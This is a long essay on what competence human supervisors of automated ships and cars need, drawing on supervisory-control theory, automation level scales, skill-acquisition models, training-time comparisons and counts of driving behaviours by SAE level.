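# Defining the competence needed to supervise autonomous systems

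## What supervising an autonomous system involves

Automation can now steer some ships, drive some cars and fly most of an airliner's route without manual control. In nearly every case, a person called the supervisor still monitors the automation and may intervene, either from on board or from a remote operations centre, where staff monitor and control the ship or vehicle from a distance. Unlike manual control, supervision involves long periods when nothing needs doing, followed by perhaps a few minutes of intense work. Regulators, shipping companies and researchers are still working out what abilities supervisors need and how to test for them.

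### One shift ashore

*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated centre of this kind, built for MUNIN, a European Union project on whether cargo ships could cross oceans with nobody aboard. One person watches six ships. The project called this person an "operator" and used "supervisor" for the shift leader who allocated the staff. Each ship has a dashboard of nine panels, each with a flag that is green when all is well, yellow when something deserves attention and red when the situation is critical. A flag changes colour only when a value has crossed a preset threshold and the ship's own controller cannot correct it.

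In one scenario, another vessel ignores its duties under the international collision regulations, and a red flag appears. The person watching has to notice it, open the deeper layers of information and judge how serious the situation is. They can alter course and speed from the workstation or ask for the captain, who is legally responsible for the ship and makes the final decision. For close manoeuvring, they both go to a separate room and steer with a joystick on a projected chart. Once the danger has passed, somebody has to decide when to return control to the automation. A paper by Rødseth in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018) considers how a ship returns from a fallback state, such as one in which it has shut down its propulsion. He expects a human to take control before the automation does.

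In the trials, one participant who was busy with several tasks missed an alarm altogether. One comment in the debriefing was, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". Some alarms came too late to act on, and others never came. Participants also complained that they could not feel the waves or hear the engines. The five participants were four master mariners and a ship's engineer, who averaged ten years at sea and had a few hours' introduction to the system. Trials this small, on a prototype with technical faults, cannot establish how often a trained supervisor would miss an alarm, but they give some reason to doubt that bridge experience alone prepares someone to supervise from a desk.

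Working centres for supervising ships from shore now exist, though most of the ships they watch still have people aboard. In February 2026 the Norwegian operator Massterly began a trial in which one technician ashore oversaw three vessels (Workboat365, *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*). Crews remained aboard, and the project's name, Chief-to-Shore, suggests that it moved the engineer's job ashore rather than the navigator's. In July 2026 Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, reported on a further step, in which a shore crew sees only the most critical information from several ships until one of them runs into difficulty. The screens then switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes responsibility for some of them. One of Massterly's three vessels, the *Marit*, was still sailing with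 two people aboard while awaiting final approval.

### Supervisory control and its five roles

Engineers have long called this kind of work "supervisory control". *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, derives the term from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, subordinates turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets a summary back. In supervisory control, a computer takes the subordinates' place. Under the strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer controls the process continuously through its own sensors and actuators. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that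 reopens the automatic doors.

The supervisor has five roles. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means putting that plan into the machine. For example, *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes a Japanese demonstration in March 2026 in which a shore centre could send a ship a new route and the ship changed course under way. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting that operation to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand. Learning means using what happened to plan better next time.

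These roles operate on different timescales. A supervisor may monitor and adjust within seconds, take longer to move from an intervention to new instructions, and take much longer to turn experience into a better plan. Dividing the work into five roles is a convention. In *Automation*, a later short essay, Sheridan lists six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. This distinction matters when writing a job description, since a supervisor can be quick with the controls but poor at working out what has gone wrong. A test confined to emergency takeovers would not assess planning, teaching or learning.

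Sheridan and Hennessy also observed that supervisors tend to act intermittently, rather than continuously as in manual control, and rely more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. Seafarers are now experiencing this change. *From captain to button-presser*, an interview study with five operators of newly automated ferries, describes navigation that runs automatically while people manage the automation and stay ready to take control. Man and Persson see the same shift from direct control to supervision when work on Nordic ferry services moves ashore.

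### Keeping track of a situation one is not controlling

A takeover is the transfer of control, planned or sudden, from the automation to the supervisor. To take over well, the supervisor needs situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition, which Man and colleagues use, has three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the collision scenario, the supervisor has to see the other ship on the chart, understand that it should give way but has not, and predict where both ships will be in a few minutes. An officer ashore has to build this awareness from screens, without the deck movement that helps an officer on the bridge maintain it continuously.

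Supervisors who watch a system without acting understand its situation less well, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Rødseth, in the Lee and Rødseth proceedings, describes a person who does not fully understand the situation and so cannot determine the right action when the system needs one. Boredom is part of the cause. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2025 that people make poor monitors and find other things to do if under-stimulated, a finding that MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) relays in the context of recent collisions between merchant ships. Opacity, the degree to which a supervisor cannot see, understand or predict what the automation is doing, makes it harder to regain an understanding of the situation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the skill to act on that understanding may also have faded from disuse.

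*A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) proposes designing the automation to alert the supervisor when it needs attention, which would free the supervisor for other work instead of having one person watch one ship on which nothing happens. (MASS, for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship, is the official term for a ship that can operate to some degree without human action.) The proposal depends entirely on the automation detecting, early enough, that it is approaching its limits. The late and missing alarms in the MUNIN trials were failures of this kind of detection.

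### What the scales of automation classify

Most discussions of how much a human must do begin with a numbered scale. The best known is in standard J3016, where the engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. The scale relies on the automation's operational design domain, or operating limits, which are the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather.

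| SAE level | What the automation does | What the human still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | At most warns, or brakes for a moment in an emergency | Drives throughout |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects the system without waiting for a prompt |
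| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving within its operating limits | May stop watching the road, but must be ready to take over on request |
| 4: high automation | Does all the driving within its operating limits and reaches a safe state by itself if something fails | Need not take over while the system is driving; may drive outside the limits |
| 5: full automation | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Chooses the destination |

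A supervisor's duties change most between levels 2 and 4. From level 3, the human no longer has to watch the road, and from level 4, the human no longer has to take over when the system cannot continue driving.

*IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) summarises the four degrees of autonomy used by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. At degree one, seafarers aboard run the ship with the help of automated decision support. At degree two, someone at another location operates the ship, with seafarers aboard and available. At degree three, the operator is still remote, but nobody is aboard. At degree four, the ship's systems determine its actions without human direction. Even then, the MASS Code, which the IMO adopted in May 2026, requires a designated master who is able to intervene.

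The SAE and IMO scales do not correspond, because SAE's levels depend on which parts of the driving the machine performs and who responds when it fails, while the IMO's degrees combine the amount of automation with where the crew is. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes four Japanese ships as "Level 4" and explains that it uses the definition for cars because the IMO is still discussing its own. By that definition, the ships navigate without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The same project has built two shore centres from which people plan routes and monitor engines, work that the level alone does not indicate.

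Rødseth and Wennersberg list other scales from the classification societies Lloyd's Register (seven levels) and DNV (five), and one for vessels on the Rhine (six), but they doubt that autonomy comes in levels. In their view, automation is either autonomous under given conditions or not, depending on whether people can trust it to work there without attention. Their test compares two times. The maximum response time (TMR) is the longest a person needs to understand the situation and take control safely. The minimum deadline (TDL) is the shortest period ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need help. Autonomy is safe only where TDL > TMR.

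The suggested values depend on staffing. For a remote operations centre, a TMR of under a minute is thought very likely, an opinion based partly on driving experiments in which about seven seconds seemed to be enough. If the crew were asleep in their cabins at night with no backup ashore, the suggested TMR is about 20 minutes, and the ship would have to detect problems at least that far ahead.

This improves on a numbered level because it accounts for the supervisor. TMR varies with the displays and with how fast a particular person can make sense of them, so nobody can show that the inequality holds without knowing something about the people on duty. But the inequality covers only time, and a supervisor could take control within the deadline and then turn the wrong way. The SAE and IMO scales are less useful here because they classify the machine and its crewing. Being "ready to take over"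 at SAE level 3 is a duty, and the scale does not describe the ability needed to carry it out.

### Competence, and things easily mistaken for it

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a stated standard under stated conditions. The British government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* follows this pattern. For each competence, its tables list the knowledge required, the ways a candidate can demonstrate the competence and the criteria for judging the result. For example, to keep operations within the law, managers of a remote operations centre need to know the rules on data networks and cyber security, which few captains would have needed to know on a ship's bridge.

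A qualification is a certificate or licence that others take as evidence of competence, but it is good evidence only for the task the examiners had in mind. The survey company OMS employs certified master mariners to pilot its uncrewed vessels from Singapore, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). Their certificates come under STCW, the international convention and code that set minimum standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. Such a certificate attests that its holder can command a ship. It may not be good evidence that the holder can supervise one through a screen, since the mariners who struggled with the MUNIN alarms were also master mariners.

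Performance on a given day is also distinct from competence. A competent supervisor will sometimes miss an alarm, and a poor one may go a year without a mistake because the automation never required intervention. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of competence, and it becomes weaker as the automation becomes more reliable. Fitness for duty is whether the person is rested, sober and well at the time, so even a competent supervisor may be unfit for a particular shift. STCW addresses fitness through alcohol limits and minimum hours of rest, which apply whatever certificate the officer holds.

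The supervisor's job is not yet settled. Britain's *RO Role Descriptor* (2025) offers only "initial considerations" on what a remote operator does and at which level of responsibility. Neither a system's level of automation nor a certificate earned on a ship's bridge can define the job. A definition of competence has to state what the supervisor must be able to do, how well they must do it, and how this can be assessed.

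## How people become expert, and what supervision leaves them to practise

To specify how well a supervisor must do the job, we need a way to grade ability. Psychologists and philosophers have described how beginners become experts, and trainers use these descriptions as grading scales. The descriptions all assume that the learner does the task many times and finds out how each attempt went. People get this practice and feedback in ordinary driving and seamanship, but often not in supervision.

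### Five stages from rules to intuition

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) introduced the best-known scale of skill in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, which the US Air Force funded. A later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004), illustrates the stages with someone learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox.

A novice follows rules about things anyone can recognise without experience, such as "shift to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10". This rule fails when the car is on a hill or heavily loaded, because shifting that early stalls it.

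An advanced beginner has met enough examples to recognise things that no list of features captures. The driver now listens to the engine, shifting up when it seems to be racing and down when it seems to be straining. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add a newer example, the tilted head of a driver in the next lane who is looking at a phone. The learner also picks up the maxim of slowing down and keeping back from such a driver.

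By the third stage, the learner can recognise so many things that attending to all of them is exhausting. The competent driver copes by choosing a plan and using it to decide what matters and what to ignore. On a curved motorway exit, this driver pays attention to speed rather than gears. They consider the road surface and the time available, conclude that the car is going too fast, and then decide whether to ease off the accelerator, lift off altogether or brake. No instructor can list every situation in advance, so the driver has to commit to a plan without knowing whether it is right, and feels responsible for the result. Dreyfus thinks that nobody gets further without this emotional involvement. He cites Patricia Benner's research, which found that student nurses who stayed detached stopped improving.

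A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain immediately feels that the car is going too fast, but still has to work out what to do. An expert takes their foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without having to work it out. Dreyfus explains that people learn to see the problem before they learn the response because there are far fewer ways to read a situation than to react to it, so reactions take more experience to learn.

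"Competent" is the third of five stages in this model, but the standard in a competence test could match any of the five. An advertisement for "competent" remote operators could therefore mean people at the third stage or people who meet the standard of such a test.

In the Dreyfuses' driving example, the learner operates the car at every stage. The table below extends the stages to people who supervise, an application of the model that has not been tested.

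| Stage | Supervising a ship from shore | Supervising a partly automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Calls the captain whenever a flag turns red, because the procedure requires it | Takes the wheel whenever the car sounds a warning |
| Advanced beginner | Recognises the kind of crowded fishing ground that tends to confuse the ship's system | Recognises a hesitant approach to a junction as an early sign of trouble |
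| Competent | Faced with three yellow flags, decides that the crossing vessel matters most, then works out whether to slow down or turn | Decides before a busy merge to watch the gap, then judges when to step in |
| Proficient | Sees at a glance that the ship has misjudged a crossing, then considers what to do | Sees at once that the car has not allowed for a merging vehicle, then chooses between braking and steering |
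| Expert | Sees the misjudgement and the correction together | Brakes or steers by the right amount without comparing options |

From the second stage onwards, the supervisor needs experience with the automation as well as with seafaring or driving. A master mariner may therefore be an expert at avoiding collisions but an advanced beginner at judging when a particular ship's collision-avoidance software is about to make an error.

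### Repetition and speed

In *Human Performance* (1967), the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described three phases of learning a skill. In the cognitive phase, the learner works out what the task requires, often by talking through the steps, and makes many mistakes. In the associative phase, the learner connects particular cues with particular actions and makes fewer mistakes. In the autonomous phase, the actions need so little attention that the person can do something else at the same time, as when an experienced driver changes gear while talking. The account fits physical skills such as steering better than it fits diagnosis, where full attention remains useful however experienced the person is.

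The power law of practice describes how performance speeds up along the way:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−a)

In the formula T(n) = T(1) × n^(−a), T(1) is the time taken on the first attempt, T(n) is the time taken on the nth, and a is the rate of learning. Researchers have fitted this curve to tasks as different as rolling cigars and reading inverted text. If a is 0.3 and the first attempt takes 100 seconds, the third takes about 72 seconds, the tenth 50 and the hundredth 25. Every doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by about 19%, so most of the improvement comes early and each later gain takes more repetitions.

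The curve describes speed, not whether the person did the right thing. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that an exponential curve usually describes one person's learning more accurately than a power law does, and that averaging many learners helps to produce the power law. The difference matters little for rough planning, because improvement requires repetition under either curve.

### Three interventions a year

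Suppose, for illustration, that an automated ship or car needs help once every 500 hours and that its supervisor watches it for 1,600 hours a year. The supervisor will then make 1,600 / 500 = 3.2 real interventions a year. On the power law with a = 0.3, the third intervention takes 72% as long as the first, and the hundredth takes 25% as long. The supervisor would take 31 years to reach a hundred interventions, while a trainee who practised five takeovers a day would reach a hundred in 20 working days.

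Some supervisors will get much less practice than the average. If calls for help come at random, about one supervisor in 25 will have none in a given year, and about one in six will have at most one. The calls will also involve different kinds of failure, such as a lost position fix or a blocked channel. If there are eight kinds, all equally common, a supervisor will meet each one once every two and a half years on average. The power law assumes repetition of the same task and has no term for forgetting between attempts, so 72% is probably optimistic.

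Better automation makes the shortage worse. If the system needs help once in 5,000 hours, the supervisor intervenes about once every three years.

In the other 1,597 or so hours, a supervisor can learn what the automation does on an ordinary day, which helps in noticing an unusual one, and can practise planning and giving instructions. The supervisor gets too little practice in intervening and diagnosing faults. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a further difficulty, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge. People who work a manual system can begin with easy situations and progress to hard ones, but an automated system tends to handle the easy situations itself, so a beginner's first task may be one that the machine could not manage.

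A supervisor who watches several vehicles intervenes more often. With six ships, as in the MUNIN simulation, a supervisor would accumulate 9,600 ship-hours a year and intervene about 19 times, reaching the hundredth intervention after five years instead of 31. However, the supervisor would know less about each ship and would have to work out its situation before intervening. If each intervention took half an hour and failures were independent, a second ship would need help during an intervention about once in ten years. A storm or a broken communications link can affect the whole fleet at once, though, and the supervisor would have had almost no practice at handling simultaneous problems, which are among the hardest situations in the job.

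Simulators can supply much of the missing repetition. Two days a year with eight failures a day would give a supervisor 16 attempts, five times as many as the job provides with one vehicle, and the instructor could choose which failures to include. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, recommend regular sessions for this reason, but note that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave when it occurs. In their 2006 report, they add that an anomaly loses its value as a surprise once crews have rehearsed it often enough.

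Simulator training probably also prepares people better for responding to problems than for noticing them, because a trainee in a simulator expects something to go wrong within the hour, unlike a supervisor 400 hours into an uneventful stretch.

### Whether supervisors' intuitions deserve trust

Dreyfus's last two stages rely on intuition, which can be wrong even when the expert is confident. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied firefighters who made good decisions very fast. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, while stock pickers generally cannot.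 Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

Supervision partly meets the first condition. Ships on collision courses behave in regular ways, and a given version of the automation may too, but an update can change how it behaves overnight. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports this problem from interviews, held between March and July 2024, with 17 private users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, an SAE level 2 system. All had used the system for at least six months, and 15 reported using it at least 90% of the time.

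Several drivers had learned to predict the car. They recognised lane markings and junction layouts that tended to cause trouble, much as the Dreyfuses' advanced beginner recognises a straining engine. One said that after a few takeovers "it wasn't as scary anymore". But another described a familiar junction where the car behaved the same way 98 times in a hundred and then did something different. A third had to rebuild trust after every software update by relearning what the car could and could not do.

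Nobody had trained the drivers to use Full Self-Driving (FSD). They learned from online videos, from a spouse who had used earlier versions, and by trial and error. "There's no instruction booklet that comes with FSD," one said. Some used the system only on roads where they knew it did well, which is sensible but limits their practice to the easier cases. One driver occasionally switched the system off to keep their own driving skills sharp.

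These interviews are reasonable evidence that taking over feels easier with practice, but they cannot show that participants became better at it, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure reaction times or check whether the takeovers were necessary. They recruited participants through social media and personal referrals, so the sample also leans towards enthusiasts. The 2024 software made enough mistakes to keep its users in practice, which a more reliable version would not do. One participant admitted falling asleep on the highway for a few seconds.

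Feedback is the weaker of the two conditions. A manual driver who brakes too late feels the car skid, but a supervisor who takes over may never find out whether the automation would have coped. A supervisor who holds back without incident cannot easily tell good judgement from luck. For a ship, engineers could record the situation and replay it in a simulator with the automation left in control. The replay would show the supervisor whether stepping in had been necessary, provided the simulated traffic behaved realistically.

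Engine rooms offer better conditions for intuition. For *Human Expertise as Technology*, Christiansen (2025) interviewed three Norwegian chief engineers as a group about faults they had noticed before the ship's monitoring system did. They had heard a failing gearbox bearing and a missing tooth on a thruster's gear wheel. One had felt through the hull that the engine was running too fast for a ship approaching port, and telephoned the bridge just before the officer there noticed. The speed regulator had stuck at full throttle. Another judged the ventilation by how hard he had to pull the engine-room door, because a fan that was faulty or running backwards changed the air pressure behind it. All three said experienced engineers could smell small fuel leaks, which the monitoring system almost never detected.

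These engineers had regular cues, because a machine under a given load sounds much the same every day. They could also get clear feedback by opening the machine and looking inside. One engineer decided not to act on a change in the sound of an inlet valve, and the engine broke down completely.

Christiansen condenses the engineers' account into a formula, V = Q × ΔS/Δt, where V is the value of the detection, Q is the observer's relative experience, and ΔS/Δt is how fast the sound is changing. Recordings can only be compared if they were made under similar load. The formula is a proposal based on one conversation, and Q has no unit or method of measurement. It does reflect the engineers' agreement that they notice change, so someone has to spend time aboard a particular ship to learn what is normal there. They also thought an expert should move on after about three years, before becoming too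 comfortable.

Three people's memories of their successes cannot establish how often such hunches are right. All three had also left the sea to teach, and Christiansen acknowledges that they may be more methodical than most engineers. The study does identify what an expert loses by moving ashore. A remote supervisor may still know what a failing bearing sounds like, but cannot use that knowledge if the centre receives only temperatures and pressures. The master mariners in the MUNIN trials also missed being able to hear the engines. Christiansen suggests building some of these cues into the monitoring system, which could help both the automation and the people who watch it.

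### What air defence crews had time to learn

The US Army's Patriot missile system can identify and engage targets automatically while a crew monitors it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft. An army board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and criticised the training for teaching rote drills when the job required judgement.

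In a 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for similar work. They estimated that a US Patriot officer could qualify in about eight months, with as few as four of them spent on the job. Enlisted operators took about nine months, and maintenance filled more than half of their initial course. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months to qualify for the equivalent Patriot post, including a year in a unit with extensive simulator training. Israeli crews also had to pass periodic practical examinations, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

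American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40 months to qualify. They spent four months at an academy, with roughly two instructors per student, then two to three years as apprentices. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the on-the-job training, though experienced ones could finish it faster. The Tesla users described something similar after an update, but the controllers had a mentor and had to be certified again before working alone.

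The report also cites the psychologist Donald Norman, who estimated that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, and Ericsson and Charness, who put the whole path from novice to expert at 10,000. Hours on watch cannot simply be counted towards these totals. If each of the 3.2 interventions calculated earlier took half an hour, a year's work would include 1.6 hours of intervening.

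Hawley and colleagues compare the length of training but not how many errors the crews made afterwards, and the American figures are estimates from conversations with experts. The comparison therefore does not prove that 31 months is right and eight months is wrong, and they do not claim that it does. In their 2005 report, they also attribute the friendly-fire incidents to the system's misclassification of aircraft. Longer training would not have corrected that, although better-prepared crews might have been quicker to doubt what they saw on the screen.

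The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Hawley and colleagues distinguish deliberate practice, in which a coach watches closely and corrects the trainee at once, from free play, in which a crew runs through a scenario with little supervision. They saw a lot of free play in army units. They also warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle as a whole. After the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, more than ten years of navy research led to a similar conclusion, that crews needed training in adapting their decisions and working as a team.

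Norman's account of learning, which the 2006 report adopts, helps explain why drills were not enough. A learner first accumulates facts, then turns them into skill through coached practice, and finally reorganises what they know by reflecting on it and comparing cases. Drills can help with the first two stages, but the last takes study and discussion. Supervisors have plenty of quiet hours, which employers could choose to use for this.

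### Using stages without trusting them too far

The Dreyfus model is popular partly because it is easy to understand, but it does not define where one stage ends and the next begins. It includes no error rate or response time for a proficient driver, so two examiners could reasonably give the same supervisor different grades. Rousse and Dreyfus reply that people do not occupy a stage permanently. A beginner tinkering with a new program may move back and forth between the first two stages, and a more advanced performer may drop back in a new situation. This is plausible, and a useful warning for anyone supervising a ship the day after a software update. But it also makes the model harder to refute, because almost any performance then fits some stage.

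There is also little direct evidence for the stages. In one demonstration that Dreyfus describes, the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that a very good player can find strong moves with little conscious calculation. But the demonstration involved only one player and did not test whether people pass through five stages to reach that level. Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy, psychologists who have studied chess expertise, object that there is no empirical evidence for distinct stages. Christiansen concedes that the model lacks empirical support but uses it because it matches how his engineers described an expert. A proper test would follow the same trainees for several years and check whether their way of making decisions changed in the predicted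 order.

The criticism most relevant to supervision concerns intuition. Dreyfus writes that an expert normally "does not even think", yet chess masters calculate many moves ahead when they have time. Rousse and Dreyfus answer that when experts deliberate, they consider how to look at the situation instead of applying rules as a beginner does. They also limit the claim that experts do not think to normal situations, and Dreyfus accepts that experts have to reason in unfamiliar ones.

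I find the limit more important than the reply.

Automation handles normal operation and alerts a supervisor when something is wrong, so even an expert supervisor will often have to reason through the problem when intervening. Jens Rasmussen called this knowledge-based behaviour. An employer who equated expertise with fast, unreflective reactions would select for the wrong quality, except in emergencies that leave only seconds to act.

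The stages are still useful for planning training. A novice needs a few clear rules, and an advanced beginner needs many examples of the automation running into difficulty, with someone to point out what to notice. A trainee approaching the competent stage needs scenarios with several problems at once and responsibility for choosing between them. For the longer term, the 2005 report by Hawley and colleagues derives a career sequence from Sheridan's five roles. A supervisor would train first in monitoring and intervening, then in learning from experience and instructing the machine, and finally in planning, with a period on the job after each step.

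The stages are too vague for setting a pass mark, and so is Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning objectives by how demanding they are. The power law at least points to something an employer can count. A log of every failure a supervisor has handled, sorted by kind and by whether it was real or simulated, would show gaps in experience that can't be seen from years of service.

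## Which skills, rules and knowledge remain with the human

A log of failures shows how much practice a supervisor has had, but an employer also needs to know which abilities the supervisor should practise. Automation takes over part of a driver's or officer's work, leaves part unchanged and adds new tasks. Researchers often sort these tasks using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's 1983 classification.

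### Three ways of controlling an action

Rasmussen distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention once a person has formed an intention. A driver following a gentle bend turns the wheel by the right amount but could not explain how. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, which the person can usually state. A driver gives way to traffic already on a roundabout because an instructor taught that rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no skill or rule fits. A driver who finds floodwater across the road has to choose a goal, such as getting home without ruining the engine, and imagine how each possible plan would turn out.

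The classification describes how a person controls an act at a given moment, not their stage of learning. Rasmussen did see a correspondence with Fitts's phases of learning, since practice tends to move a task from knowledge-based towards skill-based control. But an unfamiliar event moves it back, and the flood forces a driver with thirty years' experience to reason much as a beginner would. The three kinds of control also work together. For example, a driver who thinks "Be careful now, the road is slippery" is consciously adjusting a skill.

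A person can also read the same instrument in three ways. In Rasmussen's example, a plant operator may simply keep the needle of a flow meter at its set point. If the reading is wrong with the valve shut, the operator knows to recalibrate the meter. If it is still wrong afterwards, the operator has to think about the pipes and may suspect a leak.

The coloured flags in the MUNIN trials mostly support the second kind of reading. A red flag means the supervisor should act, but designers set its threshold for problems they foresaw. Rasmussen illustrates the danger with testimony to Congress from operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a serious accident in 1979. One had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure that covered only the accidents designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to work out which procedure to follow when nobody had written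 one for what was happening. Supervisors therefore need to know the procedures and recognise when none applies.

Rasmussen and Vicente argue in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* that an interface should support skill-, rule- and knowledge-based control without forcing people to reason about something they could handle by skill or rule.

### Counting what a driver has to do

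In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to count how much of each kind of behaviour remains with a car driver at each SAE level. They started from someone who has just passed a European driving test.

The team took 128 skills, from checking the oil to merging into traffic, from a 2006 driving-test framework written by a working group of CIECA, a driver-testing organisation. The rules came from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, where 37 of its articles contain 151 main rules for drivers, or 254 when subdivided. Nobody had published a list of knowledge-based behaviours, so the team assembled 65 from descriptions of advanced driving courses in several European countries, including recovering from a skid and interpreting what other road users are doing.

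| Behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 127–114 | 114 | 114–43 | 40–0? | 39–0? |
| Rule-based | 254 | 255–250 | 250 | 250–69*–66 | 51–29? | 29–0? |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 81–34?! | 0–?! | 0? |

The ranges depend on which system the car has and where it works. A question mark means the cell involves unknown situations or definitions. The asterisk marks the rules that apply if there is an accident. An exclamation mark means skills and rules may have faded so much from disuse that the driver has to reason them out, which would add to the knowledge-based total.

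At level 1, automatic emergency braking takes over one skill, while adaptive cruise control takes over several. A lane-centring system also takes over the rule about lane position. The number of rules can still rise to 255, because Heikoop and colleagues count SAE's description of the driver's role as an extra rule.

By level 2, the driver has 14 fewer skills to exercise and four fewer rules to follow, but 16 more knowledge-based behaviours. The additions include understanding which tasks the car handles, coordinating with it and judging when it is safe to do something else. Knowledge-based behaviours increase by about a quarter, but the total hardly changes, from 447 items to 445.

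Level 3 covers very different systems. If the automation works only in traffic jams, the driver may need everything on the level 2 list. If it works almost everywhere, 43 skills remain, such as checking the tyres and cleaning the windows, along with 66 rules on matters such as registration and loading. Three more rules apply after an accident.

These figures describe what the driver does while the automation is running. Up to level 3, the driver must also be able to take over, which brings back all the demands of manual driving. By the team's count, a level 3 driver would need to retain 128 skills, 254 rules and as many as 81 knowledge-based behaviours. This total of up to 463 items is more than a manual driver needs, yet a wide-ranging level 3 system would leave only about a third of the skills in regular use. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that relying on the human as a fallback looks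 misplaced. The full set of items matters more for defining competence than the smaller set in regular use, because an examiner who tested only what drivers do on an ordinary automated journey would miss most of what a takeover requires.

The cells for levels 4 and 5 are largely speculative. Heikoop and colleagues could not know, for instance, whether people would still own cars at these levels and check them before setting off.

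### How far the counts can be trusted

Every item counts equally, so checking the oil has the same weight as making an emergency stop. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they inferred several cells and did not test the framework empirically.

The totals also depend on how finely someone divides the task. Five of the 65 knowledge-based items concern bends: approaching them, slowing down, negotiating them, accelerating out and understanding why they are dangerous. Another team might have counted these as one item. *A new approach for Training Needs Analysis* divides a single automated driving scenario on British roads into seven main tasks, 26 sub-tasks and 2,428 operations. Neither total is wrong, but 81 should not be treated as a measured quantity.

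Some items also fit Rasmussen's definitions poorly. Resting every two hours on a night drive and dimming the dashboard are both rules. "Push and control steering", which comes from a thread on a motoring forum, becomes a skill with practice. The baseline is also inconsistent, because it describes a newly licensed driver but includes techniques from advanced courses that such a driver is not required to take.

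A more serious problem is that the method partly produces the result. Heikoop and colleagues added no new skills for assistance systems because basic driving courses did not yet teach any, but they assumed that new systems create unfamiliar situations, which count as knowledge-based. Skill-based demands could therefore only fall, while knowledge-based demands were likely to rise. An increase in knowledge-based demands is still plausible, because a driver has to understand what the car will and will not do, but there is little support for the size of the increase.

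Later research has concentrated on training rather than on checking the numbers. *A Practitioner's View of Driver Training for Automated Driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports on a focus group about training, which can identify what examiners consider important but cannot validate a count. Emily Shaw of the University of Nottingham observed that drivers of automated cars got the same training as everyone else, on the assumption that experience and a manual would be enough. The Tesla drivers who taught themselves from online videos would have had to learn the 16 additional behaviours that way too.

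The level 2 column also needs updating, because two cars at the same SAE level can leave their drivers with very different work. In 2019 the typical level 2 car combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's supervised system as designed to do all the driving to a chosen destination while the driver monitors it continuously. While that system is engaged, its driver uses far fewer than 114 skills, perhaps nearer the 43 at the bottom of the level 3 range.

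### Adding uncertainty and expertise

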